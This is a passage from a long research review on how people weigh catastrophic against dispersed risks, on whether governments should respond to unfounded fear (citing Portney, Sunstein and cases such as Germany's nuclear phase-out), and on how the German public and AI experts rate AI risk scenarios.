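Giving two people independent 50% risks of death, instead of letting one of them die for certain, treats them equally but creates a 25% chance that both die. Keeney proved that whenever people's risks are independent, making those risks more equal also raises the chance of multiple deaths. Someone determined to avoid a double death would therefore have to prefer the certain death of one person.

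*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that the conflict can disappear when the risks are linked. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% chance of dying and they can never die together. If the toss decides whether both die, each still has a 50% chance, but a double death is as likely as it can be. A hurricane or an industrial explosion threatens everyone nearby, so the risks in real catastrophes are normally linked and Keeney's proof does not apply directly to them.

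Officials can sometimes change how many people could die at once without changing anyone's risk. Suppose that 1,000 people live near stored explosives and each has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of dying. If the explosives are in one large depot, an accident kills all 1,000. If they are in ten small depots with 100 neighbors each, each person's risk and the expected deaths stay the same, but no single explosion kills more than 100.

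Two experiments on Keeney's problem gave opposite results. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for each of the 100 to face a separate 1% chance of death. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 participants accepted the certain death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks. The choice hardly involved a catastrophe, since the separate risks carry a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance of two or more deaths, usually two or three.

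### Accidents as warnings

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that no function of the number of deaths can measure an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents signal future trouble. They therefore reject the power formula. Many analysts had assumed that one large accident was worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, and disagreed only about which power to use.

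A formula that raises the number of immediate deaths to some positive power would rank the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island below a bus crash that killed one person, because the accident killed nobody at the time. But it destroyed much of a reactor's core, and people who had trusted assurances about reactor safety had reason to wonder what else the engineers had missed.

Some invented figures show how much a warning can matter. Suppose that a country has 70 reactors, each with 30 years left to run, and that a disaster at any of them would kill 10,000 people. If engineers put the chance of a disaster at one in a million per reactor per year, the expected deaths over the reactors' remaining lives are:

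70 × 30 × 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 21

Now suppose an accident that kills nobody convinces the engineers that the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise to 2,100, so someone who cares only about expected deaths should be more alarmed by this accident than by an ordinary bus crash that kills 30.

The signal argument is compatible with counting every death equally, because it concerns deaths still to come. But how seriously to take a warning depends on what operators do next. If they find the flaw and fix it at all 70 plants, the risk may end up lower than the original estimate, and continued alarm would be a mistake.

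A series of small accidents can also be a warning. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment on road accidents in which participants said officials should answer for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. People may likewise blame a railway's managers for 30 separate deaths but see one crash that kills 30 as bad luck.

### Asking people to choose

Officials have often assumed that the public wants special protection from large accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that British Rail adopted two values for preventing a death in 1994. It used the road-safety figure of £715,330 for accidents such as a single death on a platform, and £2 million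 for risks that affected large numbers of people with little control. The higher figure came from the judgments of experienced decision makers, who gave catastrophic potential as one of their reasons.

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground wanted to know how to value safety in its tunnels, so it asked its passengers. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) report the research in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. In early 1994 they held 30 discussion groups with people who used both the Underground and cars.

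Jones-Lee and Spackman report the answers of 222 people to the question of whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, while 67% disagreed and 13% were neutral. The participants then chose between two safety schemes that cost the same. Each would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one in large accidents and the other in small ones. Of the participants, 46% chose the scheme for small accidents, 23% chose the scheme for large accidents, and 31% thought the two equally good.

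Those with a preference also said how many deaths in small accidents the second scheme would have to prevent for the two schemes to be equally good. From their answers, the researchers calculated that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided that they had averaged the answers badly. If half of a group values one thing at twice another and the other half does the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the group is evenly divided. A method without this fault gave a ratio of 0.79.

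People wanted more spent to prevent a death on the Underground than to prevent one on the road. Jones-Lee and Loomes attribute the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of large accidents.

This is good evidence against the assumption behind British Rail's higher figure, but it doesn't show that passengers thought separate deaths were worse. Rheinberger and Treich say the 67% held that view, though someone who considers the two equally bad would also disagree with the statement. Many participants also doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because the causes are unique and hard to predict. If they didn't believe that both schemes would save the same number of lives, their choice was partly a judgment about which scheme would work.

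Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people mostly preferred the option with a wider spread of possible death tolls, or gave more priority to small accidents than to large ones. Three results showed the opposite and three were mixed. In one of the 13, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the larger ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

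The count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. One of the 13 results comes from a question about 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with too little serum to protect them fully. Participants could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to 50 people, leaving half with a 5% risk and half with a 15% risk. Both options had 10 expected deaths, and all but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Equal doses produce only a slightly wider spread of death tolls, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths compared with 2.96. Participants almost certainly chose equal doses for fairness, and most picked the same option when asked which was fairer.

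Wording can matter just as much. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and officials can either save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. When a later researcher described both the lives saved and the deaths, 43% chose the certain option.

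The choices may also reflect a failure to grasp large numbers. Some psychologists argue that each additional death affects people less as the total rises, a pattern they call psychophysical numbing. Under the exponent of 0.84 from the road experiment, ten times as many deaths count as only about seven times as bad. The argument that catastrophes deserve no extra weight because each victim loses as much is equally an argument against giving later victims less weight.

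Most of the questions also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, too few to destroy a society's ability to recover. The results therefore suggest that people do not want extra money spent on preventing large transport accidents. They are much weaker evidence of how people would choose between 100 separate deaths a year and a small chance of a million deaths at once.

### Why ratings and priorities differ

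These choices seem hard to reconcile with the psychometric studies, in which the hazards people dread are often those that could kill many at once. In those studies, though, people rating nuclear power could imagine any number of deaths from an accident, and many who rated it in the 1970s imagined tens of thousands or more. Catastrophic potential can then raise perceived risk by raising the number of deaths people expect. That can't happen in a choice between 30 deaths together and 30 apart, because the researcher has fixed the number.

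The kind of hazard may also raise a rating. One of the three results in which people gave large accidents more weight came from a study of nuclear power, while the exponent of 0.84 was for roads. If people disliked large death tolls as such, the same preference should have appeared in both. Participants in the nuclear study may have been responding to radiation or lack of control, or may have doubted the stated probability of an accident.

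Someone who thinks a hazard is very risky may still not make it the top priority, because priority also depends on whether money would reduce the risk and whether anyone else is already responsible for it. For example, an Underground passenger may fear a tunnel fire more than a fall from a platform, but still want the next million pounds spent on platform barriers because they are more likely to work.

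### Is extinction a special case?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, but humanity would have no future if everyone died.

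Counting only deaths supports the majority view, and giving large death tolls more weight hardly changes that. Suppose the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%. If badness is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, this catastrophe is 77% as bad as extinction (0.8^1.2 ≈ 0.77), so killing the last fifth of humanity adds only 23%. The power would have to exceed 3.1 before the last fifth mattered more than the first four-fifths. With Parfit's own figure of 99%, it would have to exceed about 69 before the last 1% mattered more than the first 99%. Parfit's argument concerns all the people who would never live, and the formula doesn't include them because it counts only deaths.

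Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order from best to worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Other groups considered catastrophes that killed the same percentages of the world's zebras, or left the same percentages of people unable to have children. Some groups read a reminder to think about the long-term future, or a description of a very long and happy future that would follow if anyone survived. The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

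| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit correctly predicted how most people would judge. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the immediate victims and neglected the long-term consequences. The zebra results support the idea that participants focused on the victims, since people probably feel less for zebras. The infertility results are weaker evidence, because they did not differ significantly from the plain version's results among the Americans.

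The reminder made more people agree with Parfit, which suggests that some had not considered the future. However, it stated that extinction would leave humanity with no future, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read it still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. They were not necessarily confused, because Parfit's conclusion depends on whether it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. In another survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans were close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better.

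The description of a happy future had the largest effect. Anyone who cared only about the people killed would have ignored it, so most participants must have placed some value on the future once they knew it would be good.

Thinking that human extinction would be very bad does not make people put its prevention first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. People disagreed more about its rank than about that of any other issue.

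People ranked preventing human extinction sixth even though the median American estimate of its likelihood was 5% in the next 100 years. For a country of 340 million, that is 17 million expected deaths over the century, or 170,000 a year, more than four times the number who die on American roads each year. Yet the median participant said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should come first. In a Chinese sample, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

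Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people, to make them notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are. This cut the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Their priorities stayed the same, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants.

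Participants' priorities did not follow the probabilities. This may reflect probability neglect, but a sensible ranking also depends on how much good the money would do. Most participants thought society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but the researchers did not ask by how much. Someone who thinks a billion dollars would barely change a 5% chance of extinction, but would certainly pay for several hospitals, could put healthcare first without neglecting probability.

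## Should governments act on dread that the evidence does not support?

In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, people gave low priority to a risk they thought was fairly large. Officials often face the reverse problem, when the public demands protection from a hazard that seems to kill almost nobody. Whether officials should provide it depends on which of three things people mean by dread.

A woman who lives beside a waste dump may die slowly and in pain if it gives her cancer. She may also lie awake worrying about cancer, whether or not she ever gets it. And she may believe that her annual chance of dying from it is 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in a million. The painful death and the sleepless nights both harm her, so a government that cares about her welfare has a reason to prevent them. Her belief about the odds is a factual error, but it keeps her awake and may lead her to sell her house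 at a loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding a quick death is worth $10 million and avoiding a slow, painful one is worth $15 million. If the dump has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing her slowly and painfully, that risk costs her $15 a year. If she worries on 100 days a year and would pay $2 to be free of each day's worry, the worry costs her $200 a year. Fear of a tiny risk can easily do more harm than the hazard. If scientists discovered that the dump was harmless, the $15 loss would disappear, but the $200 loss would continue until she believed them.

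There is some evidence that such fear does lasting harm. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes a survey of Ukrainians 20 years after the 1986 reactor accident. An extra radiation dose no larger than a year's natural background exposure was associated with lower life satisfaction. Worry is a plausible explanation, though areas with more fallout may also have had other problems, such as lost farms and jobs.

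### Road deaths after September 11

Fear can also kill people by leading them to choose a more dangerous alternative. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that some died on the road as a result.

Air passenger miles in October 2001 were 20% lower than a year earlier, and in December they were still 12% lower. Nobody recorded how many of the people who stopped flying drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked at road traffic. Americans drove 0.9% more in the first eight months of 2001 than in the same months of 2000, and 2.8% more in the last three months. Growth rose more on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, from 1% to 5.2%. The extra driving faded after about a year.

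To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine crashes a month, because 2001 had been running slightly above that average before the attacks. Fatal crashes then exceeded this baseline by 317 in the last three months of 2001 and by 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002. With 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, the total is:

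(317 + 1,188) × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

This is about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. The excess averaged 125 crashes a month. In the baseline years, the largest deviation from a month's average was typically about 115, so an excess in a single month would be weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that all 12 months were above the baseline.

Other researchers doubted that dread of flying was the cause. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reviews the dispute. In 2009 Su and colleagues pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, which made the growth in late 2001 look normal. They found no significant national increase in driving or in road deaths. Deaths had risen only in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs.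 Su and colleagues concluded that stress from the attacks had made people drive worse. If so, the attacks still caused the extra deaths, but not by making people avoid planes.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, people drove an average of 27.2 more miles a month than a year earlier. The average rise in the same months of the previous five years was 9.9 miles. Driving increased most in states with many highways and cars per person, and traffic deaths rose where driving rose rather than where people lived closest to New York. This evidence is more convincing than the test by Su and colleagues, which compared three months in each of three years and could easily have missed an increase of a few percent.

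A comment on Gigerenzer's first analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that his design could not test his hypothesis. The comment's subtitle refers to the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring what individuals did from group totals. Traffic totals can't show whether the drivers who died had given up a flight, or whether those who had did so from dread or to avoid the new security lines.

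Both explanations may be partly right. The 125 extra fatal crashes a month were an increase of about 4%, but driving grew only about two percentage points faster than it had before the attacks. Unless the extra miles were unusually dangerous, more driving explains only about half of the extra crashes, and stress or chance would have to explain the rest. Half of Gigerenzer's estimate is about 800 deaths, which is still three times the number of passengers killed on the planes.

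Attacks elsewhere had different effects. After bombs on Madrid's commuter trains killed 191 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found that people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than past trends predicted and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. Cycling in London killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the Underground. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured, an increase of 15.4%, while car casualties did not rise. The London increase is only modestly significant statistically, and most of those casualties were injuries. But the three cases suggest that the harm from avoiding a feared form of transport depends on what frightened people do instead.

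Americans who stopped flying were not necessarily foolish, because in October 2001 nobody knew whether more attacks were coming. But Gigerenzer reports that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as one nonstop flight, so a 600-mile drive is about 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces. The risk of flying would have had to rise about 50-fold before that drive became the safer choice.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

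Governments can make the same kind of substitution on a larger scale. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. Their government immediately shut eight of the country's 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017.

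The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants. It predicted how much electricity each plant would have generated with and without the phase-out. The closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. They used existing estimates of the health damage from each plant's emissions to calculate that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year.

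The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air-pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the annual cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. At their value of $7.9 million per life, the lower figure represents about 540 deaths a year. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors, or fewer than 500 a year since 2011.

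Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year in their 2020 paper. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. The benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, were worth about $0.2 billion a year in the earlier paper, or $2 billion on an extremely pessimistic assumption.

Another way to judge the policy is to ask how likely an accident would have to be to justify it. The earlier paper assumes that the phase-out affects 21 years of nuclear generation and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the highest available estimate. The break-even probability is:

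$250 billion / $750 billion ≈ 33% over 21 years

If the cost is €3 billion a year instead, it falls to roughly 9%. The paper cites an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its chance of one over 21 years was at most about 1%. The phase-out therefore fails this test even at the lowest cost estimate, unless people weigh a disaster at least nine times as heavily as the same losses spread over many years.

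Dread of accidents was only one cause of Germany's nuclear phase-out. The country's anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s, and an earlier government had already negotiated a phase-out. Closing reactors also did not have to mean burning more coal, since Germany could have closed coal plants first. But 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a particular death to a coal plant.

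The calculation also leaves out the relief that people may have felt when the reactors closed. Germany has about 83 million people, so an annual cost of €3 billion to €8 billion is roughly €36 to €96 per person. If the average German valued the relief at more than that, the phase-out would pass a cost–benefit test despite the deaths. Anyone who includes fear in such a test has to accept that it can sometimes outweigh lives.

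### A harmless contaminant

In *Trouble in Happyville*, the economist Paul Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine that they are the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. All of the adults think that a natural contaminant in their drinking water may be causing cancer, and each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for an activist group, have found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skillfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

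Portney asks whether the annual benefit of removing the contaminant is $1 million, zero or something in between. He doesn't say what the treatment would cost, or how each $1,000 divides between avoiding cancer and relief from worry. Suppose $800 is for avoiding cancer and $200 for relief from worry. The table shows whether treatment is worthwhile at two possible annual costs.

| What counts as a benefit | Annual benefit | Treatment costs $600,000 | Treatment costs $150,000 |
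|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever residents would pay | $1,000,000 | Build | Build |
| Cancer prevented | $0 | Don't build | Don't build |
| Relief from fear | $200,000 | Don't build | Build |

The case for doing what the residents want is unusually strong here, because they would be spending their own money, they all agree, and the director has told them the truth. In a real town, some people would not be afraid and would have to pay anyway. But these residents want clean water to avoid cancer, and the treatment won't help them do that. If the treatment costs $600,000, each of them would pay $600 for relief worth $200. They would never discover their loss, because they would credit the treatment for every year they stayed healthy.

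Following the evidence avoids that waste but assumes that the experts can't be wrong. Portney's assessors admit that nobody could prove the substance harmless. At $10 million per life, a resident who would pay $800 a year to avoid cancer implicitly believes that the annual risk of death is 80 in a million. For all 1,000 residents, that comes to $800,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance that they are right, the expected benefit of preventing cancer is 1% of that, or $8,000 a year. Doubt about the experts therefore doesn't justify treatment at either price. A stronger objection is that following the evidence gives no weight to the real fear of 1,000 people.

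Paying only for relief fits the distinction between real losses and mistakes, but the $200 would be very hard to measure. The director could ask what residents would pay for a pill that stopped them worrying but did not change the water. Many would refuse it at any price, because they think their worry keeps them alert to a real danger.

Portney then changes the story so that the contaminant comes from a factory whose owner has been sued. He asks readers who chose $1 million whether they would also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages, although the experts still find no evidence of harm. Many people who would let the residents spend their own money might hesitate to make the company pay. Counting only the residents' fear suggests damages of at most $200,000. The company's responsibility for the contamination is a good reason for it to pay that amount instead of the residents.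 But awarding damages for fear would also give the residents a reason to exaggerate it.

### Putting a price on fear

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has argued that agencies should routinely include fear in cost–benefit analysis. Agencies already estimate how many days of coughing or headaches a rule would prevent, and multiply by a price per day. Adler proposes doing the same for days of fear, with the price taken from surveys. For him, irrational fear counts too, because it feels just as bad. In Happyville, 100 days of worry per resident at $2 a day would give the $200,000 in the table.

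The surveys may be unreliable. The amount people say they would pay for road safety barely rises when the protection triples, and answers to questions about fear could have the same problem. Someone might offer $50 to avoid ten days of worry and $60 to avoid 100 days, so the value of avoiding one day would be $5 or 60 cents, depending on the question.

Sunstein also considers fear a real harm that leads to other harms. When people are afraid to fly or to open their mail, the economy suffers, and the scare over mad cow disease caused several billion dollars in losses. He rejects both the technocratic view that government should respond only to real risks and the populist view that it should respond to any public concern. He starts from the presumption that government should respond to a baseless fear only by informing people. If information fails and the fear is strong, he supports cheap measures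 to relieve it. The ideal measure would visibly reduce a tiny risk to zero.

By this standard, Happyville should treat its water at $150,000 but probably not at $600,000. However, regulation can also increase fear, because people may take it as a sign of danger. Sunstein gives the example of mandatory labels on genetically modified food. He adds that fear sometimes fades as people get used to a technology, and that a rule may prevent this. A government therefore needs to know how long a fear would last if it did nothing, which is harder to find out than how strong the fear is now.

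Some measures relieve fear without reducing the risk much. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, compare airport screening to the sound of a police horse at night. A squad car may be better at catching criminals, but people find the hoofbeats more comforting. The comparison makes airport screening look better than it is, because screening had failed to find weapons in numerous tests. Travelers may find it comforting only because they don't know about these failures, whereas people who hear the horse know what is protecting them.

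### Keeping panic out of policy

Sunstein would also make it harder for baseless fears to become law, partly by requiring cost–benefit analysis. An agency can't calculate the benefits of a rule without estimating how likely the harm is. He cites a 1991 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's ban on asbestos products. By the agency's figures, banning asbestos shingles would have cost $23 million to $34 million and saved 0.32 statistical lives. That is $72 million to $106 million per life, or at least seven times the $10 million used above. Sunstein accepts that including the cost of fear could change the result, but he thinks the agency should still have to estimate the probability of harm.

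Another remedy is to let specialists make more of the decisions. Elected politicians have strong incentives to respond to excessive fear, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a related tendency to take excessive preventive action, called action bias. It is especially likely when officials can get credit for acting. In the summer of 2001, for example, news reports of shark attacks led to new regulations, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. An official who does nothing about sharks gets much of the blame for any attack, but no credit if there isn't one.

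Sunstein therefore wants legislators to delegate more decisions to specialists in the executive branch, and to have specialists review proposed laws. He also supports a strong role for the White House office that checks the costs and benefits of major regulations. He would still let the public overrule specialists on questions of value.

These remedies work less well when nobody knows the probability. After letters containing anthrax killed several Americans in the fall of 2001, Sunstein thought that public fear was out of proportion to the danger, but that precautions were right because officials did not know how likely a larger attack was. When probabilities are unknown, he thinks it can be reasonable to follow the minimax rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. A cost–benefit requirement that treated an unknown probability as zero would have ruled out any precautions.

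Sunstein suggests that officials who want to calm people talk about something else and let time pass, because even reassuring discussion of a small risk can make people more worried. The health department published studies showing little evidence of harm near Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York State, but one mother looked at the page of numbers, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die. Sunstein points out that after September 11, President Bush presented flying as a patriotic act instead of emphasizing how small the risk was.

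Gigerenzer recommends almost the opposite. He wants governments to tell people that driving a dozen miles is as dangerous as taking a flight, to help them understand and control their first reactions. The two proposals may suit different cases. The Love Canal residents received numbers they could not act on, whereas a traveler who learns how dangerous driving is can choose the safer trip. Neither proposal has strong evidence behind it. Sunstein acknowledges that no particular strategy for reducing fear appears to have been shown to work.

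### Trust, incentives and people's own judgment

Shielding agencies from the public may make fear worse. Happyville's residents are frightened because they don't trust officials, so a decision by specialists they can't vote out would hardly reassure them. Changing the subject could also backfire, since residents who find out that officials deliberately avoided a topic will wonder what else they weren't told. Sunstein's institutions may therefore save money on useless rules while increasing the fear he wants to count as a cost. Letting residents choose some of the experts and watch the tests could limit the damage, though Portney's story suggests that even activists' own scientists may not convince everyone.

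Counting fear when setting budgets creates a different problem, because it rewards people for spreading fear. If 100 days of worry per person justify spending $200,000, a company that sells water filters can double the budget by doubling the worry. Sunstein considers a narrower objection, that people might have an incentive to become fearful themselves, and finds it implausible. He is probably right, since few people would make themselves afraid to get a new water plant. But he also expects interest groups to exploit public emotion by emphasizing the worst case.

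There is some evidence that organized interests can benefit from fear in this way. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the accident slowed the growth of nuclear power in democracies, especially those with large fossil fuel reserves. Construction delays also kept older and less safe reactors in use for longer. Qian attributes much of the slowdown to the political influence of energy groups. The pattern could have other causes, since a country with plenty of coal can give up nuclear power more easily. But it is a reason not to assume that fear is a neutral fact that agencies only have to measure.

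An agency could reduce this incentive by counting only fear that persists after a serious effort to inform people, and by choosing the cheapest measure that relieves it. Some incentive would remain, because the most successful campaigns have lasting effects.

People may also object that discounting their fear overrides their judgment about their own lives. This objection is strongest when they can buy protection themselves. A government has little reason to stop a Happyville resident from buying a filter for her kitchen, even if it believes she is wasting her money. The objection is weaker when acting on her fear would harm others, as when a country closes its reactors and burns more coal instead, and people downwind breathe the smoke. Those people also have a claim to safety, and they may never have shared the fear.

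### When nobody is afraid

A government that responds only to fear will neglect hazards that people accept calmly. Gigerenzer cites an estimate from 2000 that preventable medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people avoid hospitals even after learning this. A risk can also be too small for any one person to notice but still kill many people across a country. Sunstein thinks governments should act on such risks even if individuals can reasonably ignore them.

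The value of relieving fear can be added to the value of preventing deaths, but can't replace it. In a hypothetical second town, the water really does give each of the 1,000 adults an 80-in-a-million annual chance of dying, but nobody worries or would pay anything for treatment. Treatment there would relieve no fear, yet preventing the deaths is still worth $800,000 a year at $10 million per life, so treatment at $600,000 is worthwhile. If the director responded only to alarm, she would treat Happyville's harmless water and leave this town's dangerous water untreated.

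She could try to frighten the second town into demanding treatment. Sunstein notes that vivid images of illness and death are among the most effective ways to discourage smoking, and that it is much easier to increase fear than to reduce it. He thinks a democratic government may use such images against serious risks, partly because tobacco companies also appeal to emotion. But if fear is itself a harm, the campaign does some harm too. Where officials can treat the water themselves, they can prevent the deaths without frightening anyone. To reduce smoking, they need people to change their own behavior, and causing some fear may be justified if it persuades smokers to quit.

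## How does the public judge the risks of AI?

For most of the hazards in the 1978 study, researchers could compare public fear with an estimate of annual deaths. Nobody can make that comparison for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Surveys can show what people fear about AI and where they differ from experts, but seldom whether they fear it too much.

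Neither *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) nor *Charting the AI perception gap*, the other detailed study of 2026, used the original scales to place AI on the map of dread and unknown risk. *Latent Profiles* describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but it takes this from earlier work and did not measure either. The table shows the nearest evidence from the two studies.

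| Feature | Nearest evidence for AI |
|---|---|
| Dread | How positive or negative people find various AI scenarios |
| Catastrophic potential | How risky people find a scenario in which AI destroys humanity |
| Control | How risky people find a scenario in which humans can no longer control AI |
| Novelty | Not measured |
| Lack of choice | Not measured |

An AI catastrophe would probably score high on all five, since it would be unprecedented, imposed on nearly everyone and possibly fatal to billions. But "AI" also covers chatbots, hiring software and self-driving cars, so a single rating for AI would be hard to interpret.

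### Seventy-one scenarios

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) compares 1,100 members of the public in Germany with 119 academic AI experts. Both groups rated statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "is misused by criminals", for likelihood, risk, benefit and how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100, so a risk score of 42 is not a 42% probability.

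These are some of the public's average scores:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −51 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | 65 | −43 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 58 | −46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −46 |
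| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | 40 | −44 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 4 |

People thought loss of control was somewhat likely and the destruction of humanity somewhat unlikely. Surprisingly, the destruction of humanity ranked only 28th out of 71 for risk, well below AI that makes hiring decisions, and people viewed it about as negatively as loneliness.

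People thought it unlikely, but that probably doesn't explain its low risk score, because they thought AI judges even less likely and still gave them one of the highest risk scores. Across all 71 scenarios, the correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts, and neither differed significantly from zero. This looks like probability neglect, though people may have been rating how bad each scenario would be if it happened, in which case likelihood should not have affected their answers.

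A more plausible explanation is that people made what the researchers describe as rapid judgments, rather than careful assessments, on a scale with only six points. Someone who has already rated biased hiring as very risky has almost no room left to rate extinction higher. The scores are therefore useful for comparing groups of people, but they are poor evidence of how much weight people give to catastrophe.

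On average, the public gave the scenarios a risk score of 35, compared with 19 from the experts, and a benefit score of −5, compared with 15. But the experts were not calmer about everything:

| In ten years, AI... | Experts' risk score | Public's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 78 | 68 |
| determines warfare | 72 | 66 |
| independently writes news | 70 | 50 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 |
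| administers justice in legal matters | 40 | 65 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 |
| autonomously takes off, flies and lands airplanes | −13 | 37 |

The experts worried more than the public about crime, propaganda and discrimination, while the public worried more about giving AI the work of pilots, doctors or judges. This may be because the experts know more about how well software can fly a plane and how easily it can discriminate. Neither a general fear of technology among the public nor general complacency among experts would produce this pattern.

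The figures also help to show whether the two groups disagree about how risky and useful AI is or about how to weigh risk against benefit. The researchers fitted a formula for each group that predicts its overall view of a scenario from its risk and benefit scores. For the experts, it is:

overall view = −7.0 − 0.483 × risk + 0.795 × benefit

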